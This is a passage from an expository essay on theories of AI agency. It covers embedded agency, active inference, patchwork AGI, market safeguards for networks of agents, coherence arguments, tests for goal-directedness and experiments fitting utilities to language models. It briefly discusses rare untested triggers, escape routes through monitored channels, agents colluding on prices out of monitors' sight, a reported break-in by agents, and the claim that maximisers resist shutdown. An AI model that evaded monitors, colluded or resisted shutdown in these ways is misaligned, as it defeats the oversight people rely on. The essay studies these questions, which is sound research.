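The translator can fit this definition, because a fixed function that answers at once and remembers nothing may well be the best program for its machine and its job. But $U$ is the standard of whoever judges the machine, as in Legg and Hutter's measure, and the program need not represent it. Bounded optimality still gives engineers a reason to expect mistakes where accuracy takes a lot of computation and adds little to the score, as with a language that few customers use.

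Limited computation affects beliefs too. The classical agent knows every logical consequence of what it knows, including the billionth digit of pi. Levine describes a replacement, logical induction, in which the agent prices each unproved statement like a share and adjusts the prices as proofs come in. The prices count as reasonable if no fast trading strategy with limited losses could make unlimited profits from them.

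### An agent inside the world it models

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) drop a different assumption, that the agent stands outside its environment. They contrast Alexei, who is playing a video game, with Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to change. Alexei sees the game only through the screen, affects it only through the controller, and can hold all of it in his head. Emmy is smaller than her world, so she cannot store an accurate model of it. She is made of the same stuff as everything else, so she can alter herself, and her own choice is part of the world she is reasoning about. AIXI, the theoretical agent that scores highest on Legg and Hutter's measure, is in Alexei's position, and Demski and Garrabrant find the same assumption throughout the best current theories of rational agency.

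When an agent is part of the environment it reasons about, even trivial decisions can go wrong. Suppose a program can take $5 or $10 and is designed to get as much money as possible. It searches for proofs about what each choice would bring. If it finds a proof that taking the $5 brings more, it takes the $5; otherwise it takes the $10. Let $P$ be the statement "if the program takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets nothing".

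1. Suppose somebody could prove $P$. Given enough time, the program would find the proof and take the $5.
2. $P$ would then be true. Its first half describes what happened. Its second half is true because logic counts any "if" statement with a false condition as true, and the program did not take the $10.
3. The program's own logic can establish steps 1 and 2. It can therefore prove that if $P$ is provable, $P$ is true.
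4. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, says that whenever a system can prove this about a statement, it can prove the statement itself. So a proof of $P$ exists, and the program takes the $5.

Demski and Garrabrant argue that "what would happen if I did otherwise" has a clear meaning for Alexei but no agreed meaning for Emmy, so researchers may be using the wrong basic concepts. They say they are not predicting particular failures, and nobody expects a real AI to lose $5 as in the example.

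"Embedded Agency" comes closest to Drexler's work when it discusses the subsystems inside Emmy, its example of an agent that is part of the world it acts on. If Emmy wants to save the world and sets up a subsystem that only tries to make money, she contains two agents with different goals. She can also create such a subsystem by accident, because a search through a rich enough space of programs may turn up one that is itself searching for something, and its goal need only have correlated with success in the cases tested. Drexler would suggest searching for solutions without creating agents that care about them, for example finding ways to make stairs without making anything that cares about stairs. Demski and Garrabrant consider this remedy but doubt it will work, and they cite Gwern and Omohundro on the pressure towards agency.

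They also give a reason to distrust testing. Suppose a safe program prints 1 forever, and an unsafe one prints 1 for a while and then 0. Among all programs of length $L$ that ever print 0, the longest delay before the first 0 grows with $L$ faster than any computable function, so nobody can become certain that a program is safe by watching it. Engineers rarely meet this worst case by chance. Still, Drexler's plan to test a fixed version and then keep using it unchanged relies on the version having no rare trigger that the tests missed.

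### Goals as predictions

Active inference, which comes from theoretical neuroscience, replaces the utility function with a probability distribution. Levine sets it beside the classical model and shows how to translate between them. The agent has a goal distribution $g$, which says how likely each observation would be if things were as the agent wants them. The surprise of an observation $x$ is $-\log g(x)$, a number that grows as $g(x)$ shrinks. The agent scores a policy $\pi$, a rule for choosing actions, by

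$$\mathcal{F}(\pi) = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[-\log g(x_t)\right] - \sum_t I_\pi(z_t; x_t)$$

and prefers policies with low scores. The first term is the surprise it expects over time. The second is the information it expects its observations $x_t$ to give about the hidden state of the world, $z_t$.

Suppose a creature's goal distribution gives "warm" a probability of 0.9 and "cold" 0.1. Feeling warm then carries 0.15 bits of surprise and feeling cold 3.3. If warmth is 95 per cent likely with a coat and 20 per cent likely without one, the expected surprise is about 0.3 bits with the coat and 2.7 without it, so the creature puts the coat on. Levine describes a goal on this account as a prediction that the agent works to make true.

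The first term alone is equivalent to the classical model, because minimising expected surprise is the same as maximising expected utility when the utility of each observation is $\log g(x)$. The second term makes the agent value learning directly, whereas a classical agent seeks information only when it might help with a later choice. Valuing learning directly substitutes for planning far ahead and takes less computation. The information term and the goal distribution also answer the old objection that an agent that only wanted its own forecasts to come true could sit in a dark, quiet room where nothing unexpected happens.

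Of the proposals that change the agent, active inference is the most relevant to language models, because pretraining also reduces average surprise, measured on the next token of human writing. But a pretrained model has no goal distribution over observations and no actions for bringing them about. A system that had both could lower its surprise by changing the world to fit a forecast, like the footballer in LawZero's example who predicts a defeat and then plays badly. Active inference combines prediction and goal-seeking in one formula, while Bengio's design for Scientist AI is an attempt to build only the predictive part.

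### An agent made of parts

The rational-agent model also assumes that an agent has one set of preferences. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky dropped this assumption in *The Society of Mind* (1986). *Minsky’s Society of Mind & The OpenAI — Hugging Face Hack* (Ananthaswamy, 2026) recounts that Minsky thought each mind was "made of many smaller processes", none of which needs any thought to do its simple job. Minsky called these processes agents, but they are much closer to Drexler's components than to anything with goals. He insisted on this because he thought that explaining a mind by parts that already think would be circular.

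Richard Ngo, who had criticised Drexler's AI services model in 2019, proposed a coalitional view of agency in a 2025 essay, *Towards a scale-free theory of intelligent agency*. In this view, an agent is a coalition of parts that have their own beliefs and goals and have found a way to cooperate. He wants one theory to apply at every scale, from the drives within a person to a company or a country.

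The parts' utilities could simply be added together. The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that, under a mild condition, if a group and all its members maximise expected utility, the group must maximise a weighted sum of its members' utilities. The economist Peter Diamond objected that such a sum takes no account of fairness. Suppose two equally weighted parts both want an hour of computing time that they cannot split, worth 1 to whichever gets it. Giving it to either part scores 1, and tossing a coin scores 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. The sum gives no reason to prefer the coin, though each part might refuse to cooperate without it. A coalition that does prefer the coin breaks the independence condition of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, so it is irrational by the classical definition, even though tossing the coin would be a sensible way for the parts to cooperate.

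The parts also have an incentive to exaggerate what they want, so a coalition needs rules that reward honesty. Ngo proposes this as a research direction and has no complete mathematical theory of it.

Applied to the three systems that Drexler's side relies on, the repairs come out unevenly:

| Repair | Translator | Pretrained language model | Pool of services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisficing | No: it doesn't search | No, for the same reason | Only services that search, such as a bridge designer |
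| Bounded optimality | Yes, by the judge's standard | Yes, by the judge's standard | Yes, by the judge's standard |
| Embedded agency | No: it weighs no actions | No, for the same reason | Conflicts between parts, if one agent owns them all |
| Active inference | The predictive half | The predictive half | Only if the pool has a shared goal |
| Coalitional agency | No: its parts want nothing | At most, the characters it writes | Only if the services have goals |

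Bounded optimality can be applied to any system, but only if the goal is supplied from outside the system. The other proposals describe agents more realistically. A coding agent with limited memory, running on a computer that it can modify, is surely more like Emmy than like Alexei. But these proposals describe the limits or internal divisions of a system that already has aims, so, like the original model, they don't cover systems without aims.

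### Patchwork AGI

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) keeps the model of the individual agent but widens the unit of analysis from one agent to a network of agents. Most safety work assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do any task that people routinely do, will arrive as one system from one developer. The paper argues that AGI may first appear as a network of agents that each fall short of general intelligence but have complementary skills.

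The example is a financial report produced by a group of agents, none of which could have produced it alone. One agent takes the request and asks a second to find news and company filings. A third extracts the revenue and income figures, and a fourth writes and runs code to analyse the trends. The first agent then writes the summary.

The main reason to expect this is cost. The best general model is too expensive for most jobs, so businesses buy cheaper agents that are good enough, and shared communication standards let those agents find and hire one another. The group's ability could then rise suddenly when someone introduces a better program for assigning tasks, even if no individual agent improves. People might not notice the patchwork, because nobody would have built it as a single product. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups that routinely solve problems no member can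 solve alone, and for dense clusters of agents that stay together.

They also cite the weakness of individual agents, whose time horizons on software tasks were then mostly below three hours. METR's figures passed 16 hours within months, which weakens this argument but not the one from cost.

*Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that groups can outdo their members. The study gave agents a shared directory and no assigned roles, and compared them with the best of the same number of agents working alone. On ARC-AGI-3, a test of solving unfamiliar problems, a communicating team did as well as four times as many separate agents, and the advantage grew with the size of the team. Another task was to write the smallest possible program that recognises handwritten digits. Four communicating agents got it down to 1,957 bytes,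 compared with 3,160 for the best single agent and 2,461 for the best human entry.

Agents working separately could do better than agents that talked when computing power was short or when nothing clearly measured progress. That may partly reconcile the result with Naam's finding that extra agents soon stop helping on hard problems, since many hard problems give little feedback along the way. The experiment supports only part of the patchwork idea, because the agents in each team ran on the same model and so gained from sharing discoveries, not from complementary skills.

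### Rules for a market of agents

Tomašev and colleagues want the agents to do business in a virtual market with rules that make the whole network safer. Their proposals include:

- Insulation: agents trade inside a closed environment, monitored gates control every channel to the outside, and people approve consequential actions.
- Identity: each agent carries an unforgeable identifier tied to a legal owner.
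- Deposits: an agent puts up a bond before a high-risk task and forfeits it if an independent overseer finds malice or negligence.
- Taxes: an agent pays for the costs it imposes on others. One that fills a shared database with material 95 per cent of which is already there pays a high fee.
- Circuit breakers: a sudden surge in transactions slows or halts trading, as on a stock exchange.
- Capability caps: if a group's success rate jumps, the market isolates it and limits its computing power.

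Three more layers surround the market: minimum safety standards for each agent, constant monitoring, and external law and insurance. The hope is that the layers will fail for different reasons, so that one can catch problems that another misses.

Tomašev and colleagues think such a system might be easier to govern than a single AGI, because regulators can see transactions between agents but not the inner workings of one large network. They also acknowledge several difficulties. A market is valuable only if it affects the outside world, and every channel to it is a possible escape route. Human approvers could face more requests than they can read. Safety checks cost money, so careful agents may lose business to careless ones unless buyers pay extra for certified safety. Pricing programs can also learn to keep prices high together without exchanging messages, which would leave monitors little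 evidence of collusion.

Several of these rules work only on participants that respond to incentives. A fine does not change the behaviour of a document parser that is a fixed function. The parser's owner may replace it, but then the fine is ordinary regulation of a company. Tomašev and colleagues cite Drexler's services as a precedent. However, Drexler made his components safe by giving them narrow tasks and no stake in the result, whereas a market gives every participant something to gain or lose. Training agents to earn money in such a market could produce the independent goals that Drexler's design was meant to avoid.

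They also leave open what kind of collective the network would form. It could resemble a corporation, with aims that differ from its members', or a financial market, where prices combine everyone's knowledge and nobody is in charge. Researchers have proposed formal tests for whether a group is a collective agent, and the question has become more urgent after incidents such as the one in which a group of OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

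### Intelligence as a social product

*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, *Science*, 2026) goes further and argues that intelligence has always been social. It calls the picture of a single mind improving itself to godlike ability "almost certainly wrong". In its account, each earlier leap in intelligence created a larger social unit without much changing individual brains. Language let knowledge build up across generations, and writing and law let institutions plan over longer periods than any member could. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand their role in the economy, but the larger system worked anyway.

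Their most striking evidence comes from the reasoning of single models. Reasoning models are language models trained by reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of thought before answering. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) gave 8,262 problems to two of them, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to ordinary models from the same families. They then used another language model to detect signs of conversation in the reasoning, such as questions followed by answers, changes of viewpoint, and the reconciling of opposed views. After controlling for the problem and the length of the text, they found questions followed by answers about 35 percentage points more often in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning than in its ordinary counterpart's, and changes of viewpoint about 21 points more often. On one chemistry problem, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning included an objection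 to its own first reading of a molecule, while the ordinary model's went straight on to a wrong answer.

Kim and colleagues also tried to show that the conversation helps. When they strengthened an internal feature linked to expressions of surprise in conversation in a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1, accuracy rose. Separately, they rewarded small models for correct answers in the right format. The models began to question themselves and change viewpoint, although they were not directly rewarded for either, and models first trained on dialogues improved faster than those first trained on monologues.

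Evans and colleagues conclude that the conversational structure "causally accounts for" the models' advantage on hard problems. That claim is rather strong, because the interventions show that conversation can help in fairly small models, but the figures for the large ones come from comparing models that also differ in other ways. The models had already learned to write arguments between characters during pretraining, so reinforcement may simply have favoured a skill they had.

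The voices are also poor candidates for separate agents. They share one set of parameters, training rewarded them jointly for one answer, and they disappear when the answer is complete. Similarly, a person who argues with themselves before buying a house still makes one purchase. The rational-agent model doesn't specify how an agent reaches a choice, so a defender of the model can accept every result in the study.

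The historical argument also has a gap. Human intelligence grew through groups partly because nobody could enlarge a brain or copy its contents, whereas developers can do both with a neural network. History shows that societies can be much more capable than their members, but it is weak evidence that a single system cannot become very capable too.

Bratton and colleagues applied the view to today's products in their September essay for the DeepMind Institute, arguing that people will have to learn to govern networks of AI agents and live within them. The consultant Mark Neely quotes the essay's main claims in *Agent networks* (2026). Bratton and colleagues write that an agent "appears singular, but is a multitude", because it is a temporary assembly of models, memories and tools. They locate a network's intelligence in "the embedded rules, procedures, precedents, and feedback mechanisms of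 the scaffold" (the software that connects the parts), and argue that a good scaffold can often outperform a single model that is nominally smarter. Neely accepts this as an account of performance but wants a named person to be accountable for the whole system, because a regulator cannot inspect an assembly that keeps rearranging itself.

To keep AI systems safe, Evans and colleagues propose institutional alignment. They compare training on human feedback to a parent correcting a child, and say this method does not scale to billions of agents. Societies rely instead on institutions with defined roles. A court functions because everyone knows what a judge, an attorney and a jury do, whoever fills those roles. Governments could likewise run AI systems that check other AI systems. For example, a labour department could use one to audit a company's hiring software for discrimination.

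A role defined by its task is very close to what Drexler means by a service, and some roles need no agent to fill them. A translation program could serve as the court's interpreter without wanting anything. But the court relies on each attorney to press a client's case against the other attorney's resistance, so anything that fills that role has to pursue a goal.

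## Whether calling a system a utility maximiser rules anything out

Better models of agents still leave out systems without aims, but that gap would be unimportant if the older coherence argument is right. It holds that capable systems will come to maximise expected utility whatever their designers intended, because a system that chooses inconsistently keeps losing things it values. Critics answer that every system, even a robot that only twitches, already maximises some utility function, so calling an advanced AI a utility maximiser would tell us nothing about what it will do. If they are right, the rational-agent model can describe all intelligent systems only if it rules out no behaviour.

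### The money pump

The standard illustration is a money pump. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) describes someone who prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince, and a quince to an apple. Suppose this person has an apple and 100 coins, and will pay 1 coin to swap any fruit for one they prefer.

1. A trader offers the quince for the apple. The person accepts and now has C and 99 coins.
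2. The trader offers the pear for the quince. The person now has B and 98 coins.
3. The trader offers the apple for the pear. The person now has A and 97 coins.

Each swap was an improvement by the person's own preferences, yet the cycle cost 3 coins and ended with the same apple. After 33 cycles, the person has 1 coin left. No utility function fits these preferences, because it would need $U(A) > U(B) > U(C) > U(A)$, which would make $U(A)$ greater than itself.

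The argument about AI generalises from this example. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in at least one way the system cares about and no worse in any other. Supporters claim that any system whose preferences fit no utility function is liable to follow dominated strategies, and that a sufficiently advanced system will not follow them. They conclude that sufficiently advanced systems will choose as expected-utility maximisers do. Many add that such maximisers will gather resources and resist shutdown.

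However, being open to exploitation does not by itself change a system. According to AI Impacts, the system must also be able to detect the inconsistency, and the likely losses must be large enough to matter. It must treat those losses as a reason to become consistent, and be able to alter its own preferences. Someone who meets the fruit trader once a year may reasonably decide that the losses are too small to justify changing their preferences.

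### A utility function for any behaviour

In 2018 Rohin Shah argued that the conclusion, even if it is true, rules out no behaviour. Just as a utility function can reward a translator for exactly the string it returned, another can assign 1 to whatever history a system produces and 0 to every other history, so that the system maximises utility perfectly.

Consider a robot on a rail that makes two moves and always goes left, then right.

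| History | Utility |
|---|---|
| Left, left | 0 |
| Left, right | 1 |
| Right, left | 0 |
| Right, right | 0 |

The robot's first move, left, keeps a utility of 1 within reach, while going right would guarantee 0. Its second move, right, gives 1, while going left would give 0. Both moves are therefore optimal. If the robot's program were "right, right" instead, we would only have to move the 1 to the bottom row.

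The method also works for longer runs and for environments that respond to the robot's actions. We can assign a utility of 1 to each step at which the robot does what its program specifies, given everything that has happened so far. If the robot's actions affect how long it runs, however, departing from the program once might gain it many extra steps and so more total utility. We can prevent this by setting utility to 0 from the first departure onward.

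Shah's construction also weakens the money pump as evidence of circular preferences. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, imagines an airline that claims to have money-pumped a traveller who paid to fly to Paris and then paid to fly back, when the traveller wanted a holiday. The fruit trader's customer might likewise enjoy trading, so an observer can't tell from the trades alone that the customer's preferences are circular.

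Drexler makes a similar point with trivially rational systems, such as those that act only once or value all outcomes equally. A system that does nothing is another example, since it accepts no trades that could drain its resources. Drexler adds that such systems can use reasoning of any scope. For example, a system could study bridge design for a year, give one answer and stop. It would meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, but we could not infer from this that it wanted to keep running.

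Shah also imagined a world without uncertainty, in which an AI foresees every result of its actions. An argument for AI risk ought to work there too. But the continuity and independence conditions concern probabilities, so almost all that remains of the theorem is that preferences aren't circular. It would be very strange if that alone showed that a machine will take over the world.

On Shah's reading, the theorem shows how to describe choices compactly. Ten outcomes form 45 pairs, so a full list of choices between them has 45 entries. If the preferences aren't circular, a ranking of the ten outcomes can replace the list. Giving each outcome a utility also determines every choice between lotteries over them. But the theorem allows any ten utilities, and how dangerous an AI is depends mainly on which outcomes have high utilities.

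### What counts as an outcome

Shah's construction works only if utility can depend on the system's own actions. If utility depends only on outcomes, the claim that a system maximises it can be false. Suppose the fruit trader's customer cares only about the fruit and coins they end up with, and prefers more coins to fewer. An apple and 97 coins is then worse than an apple and 100, and the loss can't be explained by saying that the customer enjoys trading.

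The same restriction applies to the robot. We can number the positions along the rail from left to right and assume that utility depends only on where the robot stops.

1. Starting from position 0, the robot goes left, then right, and stops at 0. Two moves to the right would have taken it to 2. If its moves were optimal, $U(0) \geq U(2)$.
2. Starting from position 2, it stops at 2, although two moves to the left would have taken it to 0. If its moves were optimal, $U(2) \geq U(0)$.
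3. Both can be true only if $U(0) = U(2)$.

The same reasoning applies to any two positions two steps apart. The robot can be a maximiser only if it is indifferent between them. Richard Ngo has pointed out that limiting such indifference requires a judgement about how much is too much.

The assumption that utility depends only on results does not follow from any theorem. Ngo argues that it would also exclude many reasonable preferences. For example, an author may want a book to have at least one reader in each of the next thousand years, and no snapshot of the world at a single moment could show whether this had happened. Ngo notes that the same is true of Drexler's services, whose limits on time and resources concern how they do a task as well as how the world ends up. Assuming that advanced AI has preferences only about end states therefore excludes the systems that Drexler wants to include.

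Preferences about actions are possible, and they can also be useful. A forum post, *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will ...*, describes a trading program that maximises only profit and a second program that imitates it. The second gets utility 1 for copying the first program's trade when that trade is legal, or for making no trade when the first would break the law. This second program maximises a utility function and can compete well, but it follows a firm rule against breaking the law.

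Such a program may be harder to train, because profits come in daily while courts take years to decide what was legal. The post suggests training the profit-seeker first and then training a second system to imitate it under constraints, at very roughly twice the cost. It concedes that this fails if the profit-seeker could do harm before anyone can copy it. It concludes that people should argue directly about which agents are easier to train, which ones companies will prefer, and which will last once AI systems do AI research.

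A recent defence of the coherence argument appeals to training. Reinforcement learning usually scores later outcomes, so a strategy that runs in circles scores badly, and training would remove a preference for it. A commenter accepted this but pointed out that the missing premise, that outcomes matter to the system, then comes from facts about training and not from the theorem. The premise is easier to defend now that developers train systems heavily on tasks with checkable results, but it is still not certain, because a system can pursue something other than what its training rewarded.

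### A pressure towards consistency

Grace, who also wrote the AI Impacts summary, argues that consistency makes some behaviour more likely even if it rules none out. She also says that whether a system is coherent depends on its actual preferences and beliefs, not only on what an observer can read into its behaviour.

Two couples are sitting in parked cars. One couple is happily talking. In the other car, one person wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. Neither car is moving, but the second couple has a reason to change something and will probably drive off once they agree.

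Grace applies this to an imaginary program called Assistant-Bot. It buys its user a gym membership for \$5 a week, upgrades to a \$7 membership that adds morning classes, and then accepts a \$1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays \$6 a week, \$1 more than at the start, for added classes they can't attend. Assistant-Bot might have wanted exactly this sequence. But if it wants its user to have both money and a good membership, and weighs the two differently from one choice to the next, it has reason, by its own standards, to change how it chooses.

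Grace expects that becoming more consistent would leave a system mostly unchanged but less conflicted. A creature that treats a red ball as worth anywhere from ten to fifteen blue ones is more likely to settle on twelve than to start valuing one exact sequence of purchases. Consistent systems also waste less effort. A company that goes through three chief executives with different plans makes little progress on any of the plans. Greater consistency should therefore usually make a system more goal-directed, and rarely produce something like the twitching robot.

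She offers these as plausible hypotheses and does not know how strong the pressure is. That pressure has not made humans consistent in hundreds of thousands of years, though she notes that computers have sometimes changed much faster.

Ngo replied that Grace had not explained what an internal preference is. The closest she came to defining one was as a tendency to produce actions that favour certain outcomes in a range of circumstances, which again describes behaviour. Ngo compared utility to the health points of video game characters, who die when their points run out. Health points are obviously related to real health, and someone could prove theorems about them. But a surgeon who tried to design an artificial liver with as many health points as possible would have learned nothing about cells or metabolism.

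Another commenter thought that theorems showing how doctors should use health points in an emergency would be a great advance. Ngo agreed that they might help doctors set priorities, much as utilities help economists, but he did not agree that they would help anyone design an organ or an AI. This seems right, because a concept can guide choices without describing the mechanism that makes them.

Shah's reply to Grace resolved much of their disagreement. Shah accepted that a system with weak or conflicting goals may have reason to pursue them more consistently, but had meant to dispute the inference that a system has goals because it is intelligent. Shah thought it plausible that even a superintelligent expert system might not care about anything. Both ended up expecting systems with goals to face some pressure towards consistency, though its strength is unknown, and systems without goals probably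 to face none.

That picture fits the systems in dispute quite well. A translation program has no preferences to make consistent. Its owner does, and will correct the program if it translates one term in two ways in the same contract. The correction makes the program more useful to the owner but doesn't give it aims. A coding agent has something closer to preferences while it works on a task, so Grace's argument applies more to it.

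### Preferences with gaps

A system that has preferences and avoids exploitation may not maximise expected utility. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley examined the theorems that AI safety writers cite and found none that rules this out. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not mention exploitation. "Dutch book" arguments, which concern bets that guarantee a loss, constrain only an agent's beliefs. The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes completeness, one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions. Omohundro's derivation omits this condition.

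Completeness is a restriction, because an agent can lack a preference between two options without being indifferent. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten one-dollar bills will choose the first pot if it gains an eleventh. But someone with no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still have none if the egg comes with an extra dollar. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and no utility function can represent it.

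A trader might try to exploit the gap. The agent could have the egg and a dollar, but it has no preference between that and the album, and it takes the album. The trader then offers the egg alone in exchange for the album, and again the agent has no preference. If it accepts, it ends up with the egg but without the dollar it could have had.

But the agent's preferences never require it to accept. It can follow a policy of never choosing anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. It passed up the egg with the dollar, so it refuses the egg alone and keeps the album. Thornley shows that this policy blocks every money pump that exploits gaps in the agent's preferences, and never requires the agent to act against those preferences. The proof assumes that the agent's strict preferences don't run in a circle, that it knows in advance which trades are coming, and that it can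 take its later choices into account.

One critic replied that a trader could swap goods in whichever direction the money pump required, because an agent without a preference would not object. Thornley's policy gives the agent a reason to object. Others said Thornley had defined "coherence theorem" too narrowly, since many results do connect avoiding some kind of loss with some kind of consistency. That is a fair point about the phrase, but it does not show that avoiding such losses requires a single utility function. In practice, the policy also needs memory, and a system that forgets every conversation can't tell what it refused in the last one.

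Thornley's claim that a sensible agent may fail to maximise utility and Shah's claim that everything maximises it can both be true. Shah starts from behaviour and invents preferences to match, while Thornley asks whether a utility function can represent the preferences an agent already has. Neither finds a way to infer that a system will seek power from the fact that nobody can exploit it.

### Tests that a system can fail

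The label "utility maximiser" is informative only if some systems don't qualify for it. Ronny Fernandez, replying to Shah, suggested calling a system goal-directed when treating it as a maximiser is the best way to predict it. We could work out a chess program's next move by hand from its source code, but it is far easier to ask which move would help it win. A program that repeatedly prints "it twitches" predicts the twitching robot just as well as a much longer program that models the universe and applies Shah's special utility function.

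Shah objected that the best way to predict something depends on who is predicting. Many people without technical training can best predict what their laptops will do by imagining that the laptops have aims, yet they need not worry that laptops will take over. A defender can answer that a mouse is also goal-directed without being dangerous, because danger also depends on how good a system is at getting what it seeks. Even so, whether a system counts as goal-directed should not depend on how little the observer knows about it.

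Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, replace the human observer with a calculation. They compare two kinds of explanation for a record $h$ of a system's inputs and outputs. A device follows a direct rule from inputs to outputs. An agent has a utility function and usually picks the action that serves it best, with some allowance for mistakes. Starting from even odds, the probability that the system is an agent is

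$$P(\text{agent} \mid h) = \frac{M_g(h)}{M_g(h) + M_d(h)}$$

Here $M_g(h)$ is the weighted sum of the probabilities that all the agent explanations assign to the outputs in the record, and $M_d(h)$ is the same sum for the device explanations. In one version, an explanation that takes $\ell$ bits to write down has weight $2^{-\ell}$, so shorter explanations count for more.

Suppose that a 10-bit goal and a 20-bit rule both predict a system's outputs perfectly, and that these are the only explanations considered. The probability that the system is an agent is $2^{-10}/(2^{-10} + 2^{-20})$, or about 0.999. For the twitching robot, the rule might take 5 bits. Shah's utility function has to contain the same rule and more, so it might take 15. The probability that the robot is an agent is then about 0.001. Shah's utility function still fits the robot's behaviour, but its extra length makes it a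 less probable explanation than the rule alone.

Orseau and colleagues illustrate the idea with three examples from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A falling stone is a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why it follows a parabola. A thermostat is borderline, because "heat when it is cold" and "keep the room near this temperature" are about equally simple. The policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, is more naturally described as an agent, even when it plays without searching ahead, because its goal of winning at Go is much simpler to state than the huge list of numbers that makes up its rule.

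They also tried the method on a triangle that moves around a grid containing four coloured balloons. The agent explanations allowed only four goals, one for each balloon, whereas the device explanations covered about $10^{14}$ rules, such as following the walls. Some paths looked more like an agent's and others more like a device's. A triangle that changed goals could still count as an agent if it did so rarely.

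The test's result does not depend only on whether a system is a fixed function. AlphaGo's policy network and a translation program are both fixed functions, yet the test might give different results for them. The phrase "translate correctly" is short, but it is only useful for prediction together with a standard of correct translation, which would take an enormous amount of text to write down.

The choice of weights is a weakness of the test. Orseau and colleagues consider weights that also penalise slow calculation, and warn that nearly everything may then look like an agent, because agent explanations aren't penalised for the calculation that planning takes. They propose to correct this with a heavier penalty on long utility functions. This is sensible, but it makes the answer in close cases depend partly on how someone has tuned the test.

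In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) raise a different objection, that the comparison is based only on what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is perfect for stopping the water, so by this comparison it might wrongly count as an agent. They instead test whether a system would act differently if its actions had different effects and it had a way to learn this. A firm that learns its customers have become more sensitive to price will change its prices, but the rock would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

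Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chooses with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. Its chance of getting the cheese if it chooses right is

$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.7$$

If the mouse chooses left, the chance is 0.3. If the experimenter then puts the cheese on the right only a tenth of the time and lets the mouse learn this over repeated trials, the two chances swap, and a real mouse will start going left. A clockwork mouse that always goes right made the same choice as the real mouse at first, but it fails the test because it keeps going right after the change.

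A thermostat also fails the test, because if someone rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. They say the same of most systems trained by reinforcement learning. The training process adapts, but the trained system generally does not, because its policy no longer changes.

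This account describes a recommender well. No single version of the recommender adapts to a change in what holds people's attention, but the company's cycle of testing and replacing versions does. The account also suggests that a translation program is an agent only in combination with its developers, who would retrain it if its outputs began to have different effects. Language models are harder to classify, because a model with frozen parameters can still read that a command now deletes files instead of copying them, and choose another command.

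*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) bases its definition of "functional agency" on this test, partly because the test involves no claim about conscious experience. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), which Kenton and colleagues' work inspired, is more critical of the formal version. The algorithm needs a causal model that separates ordinary variables, such as the mouse's position, from "mechanism" variables, such as the rule by which the mouse chooses. Kenton and colleagues do not define what makes a variable a mechanism. Researchers can describe essentially the same situation with or without mechanism variables, but the algorithm finds an agent only when they are included. The algorithm is also a theoretical tool that is hard to apply to real systems.

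The informal test holds up better against this criticism, since an experimenter can change what an action does, tell the system, and see whether it behaves differently. But a system can pass with much less agency than the alarming predictions assume. Kenton and colleagues say that Ngo means a much stronger kind of agency when he describes goal-directed systems that plan and pursue large-scale aims. A mouse passes their test, and so could a coding agent that drops its goal once the task is finished.

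## Whether trained models behave as if they had one goal

A coding agent that keeps working on a bug has a goal, but the goal was assigned by a user and ends with the task. A lasting goal, held across tasks, would also affect how the system writes essays or gives advice, whatever its users asked for. Soares's more alarming claim is about lasting goals, although a system can also do a lot of harm while pursuing an assigned one. Since 2025, researchers have tested language models for both kinds and found much better evidence for assigned goals.

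### A utility function fitted to 500 outcomes

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) present the best-known evidence that language models have coherent preferences. They assembled 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as the model receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed pairs of these states to 23 models and told each model to reply only "A" or "B" to indicate which it preferred. A model's answer can change from one attempt to the next, or with the order of the options, so they asked each question repeatedly in both orders and recorded how often the model chose each state.

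They then looked for utilities that would reproduce the answers. Each outcome $x$ gets an average utility $m_x$ and a variance $v_x$, which allows for inconsistent answers. To predict a choice between $x$ and $y$, they divide the difference in average utility by the combined spread:

$$d = \frac{m_x - m_y}{\sqrt{v_x + v_y}}$$

The predicted probability that the model chooses $x$ is then $\Phi(d)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. Suppose a parrot has an average utility of 2 and a bicycle 1, each with a variance of 0.5. Then $d$ equals 1, and the predicted probability that the model chooses the parrot is about 84 per cent. If a model's choices formed cycles or followed no pattern, no set of utilities would predict them well.

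The fit improved steadily as models became more capable. Mazeika and colleagues also checked sampled sets of three outcomes for circular preferences, like those of the fruit trader's customer. Coin tosses would produce a circle a quarter of the time, but the largest models produced one less than 1 per cent of the time. Those models also valued a lottery at close to the average utility of its prizes, as the classical formula requires. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, they named their highest-utility option in over 60 per cent of cases.

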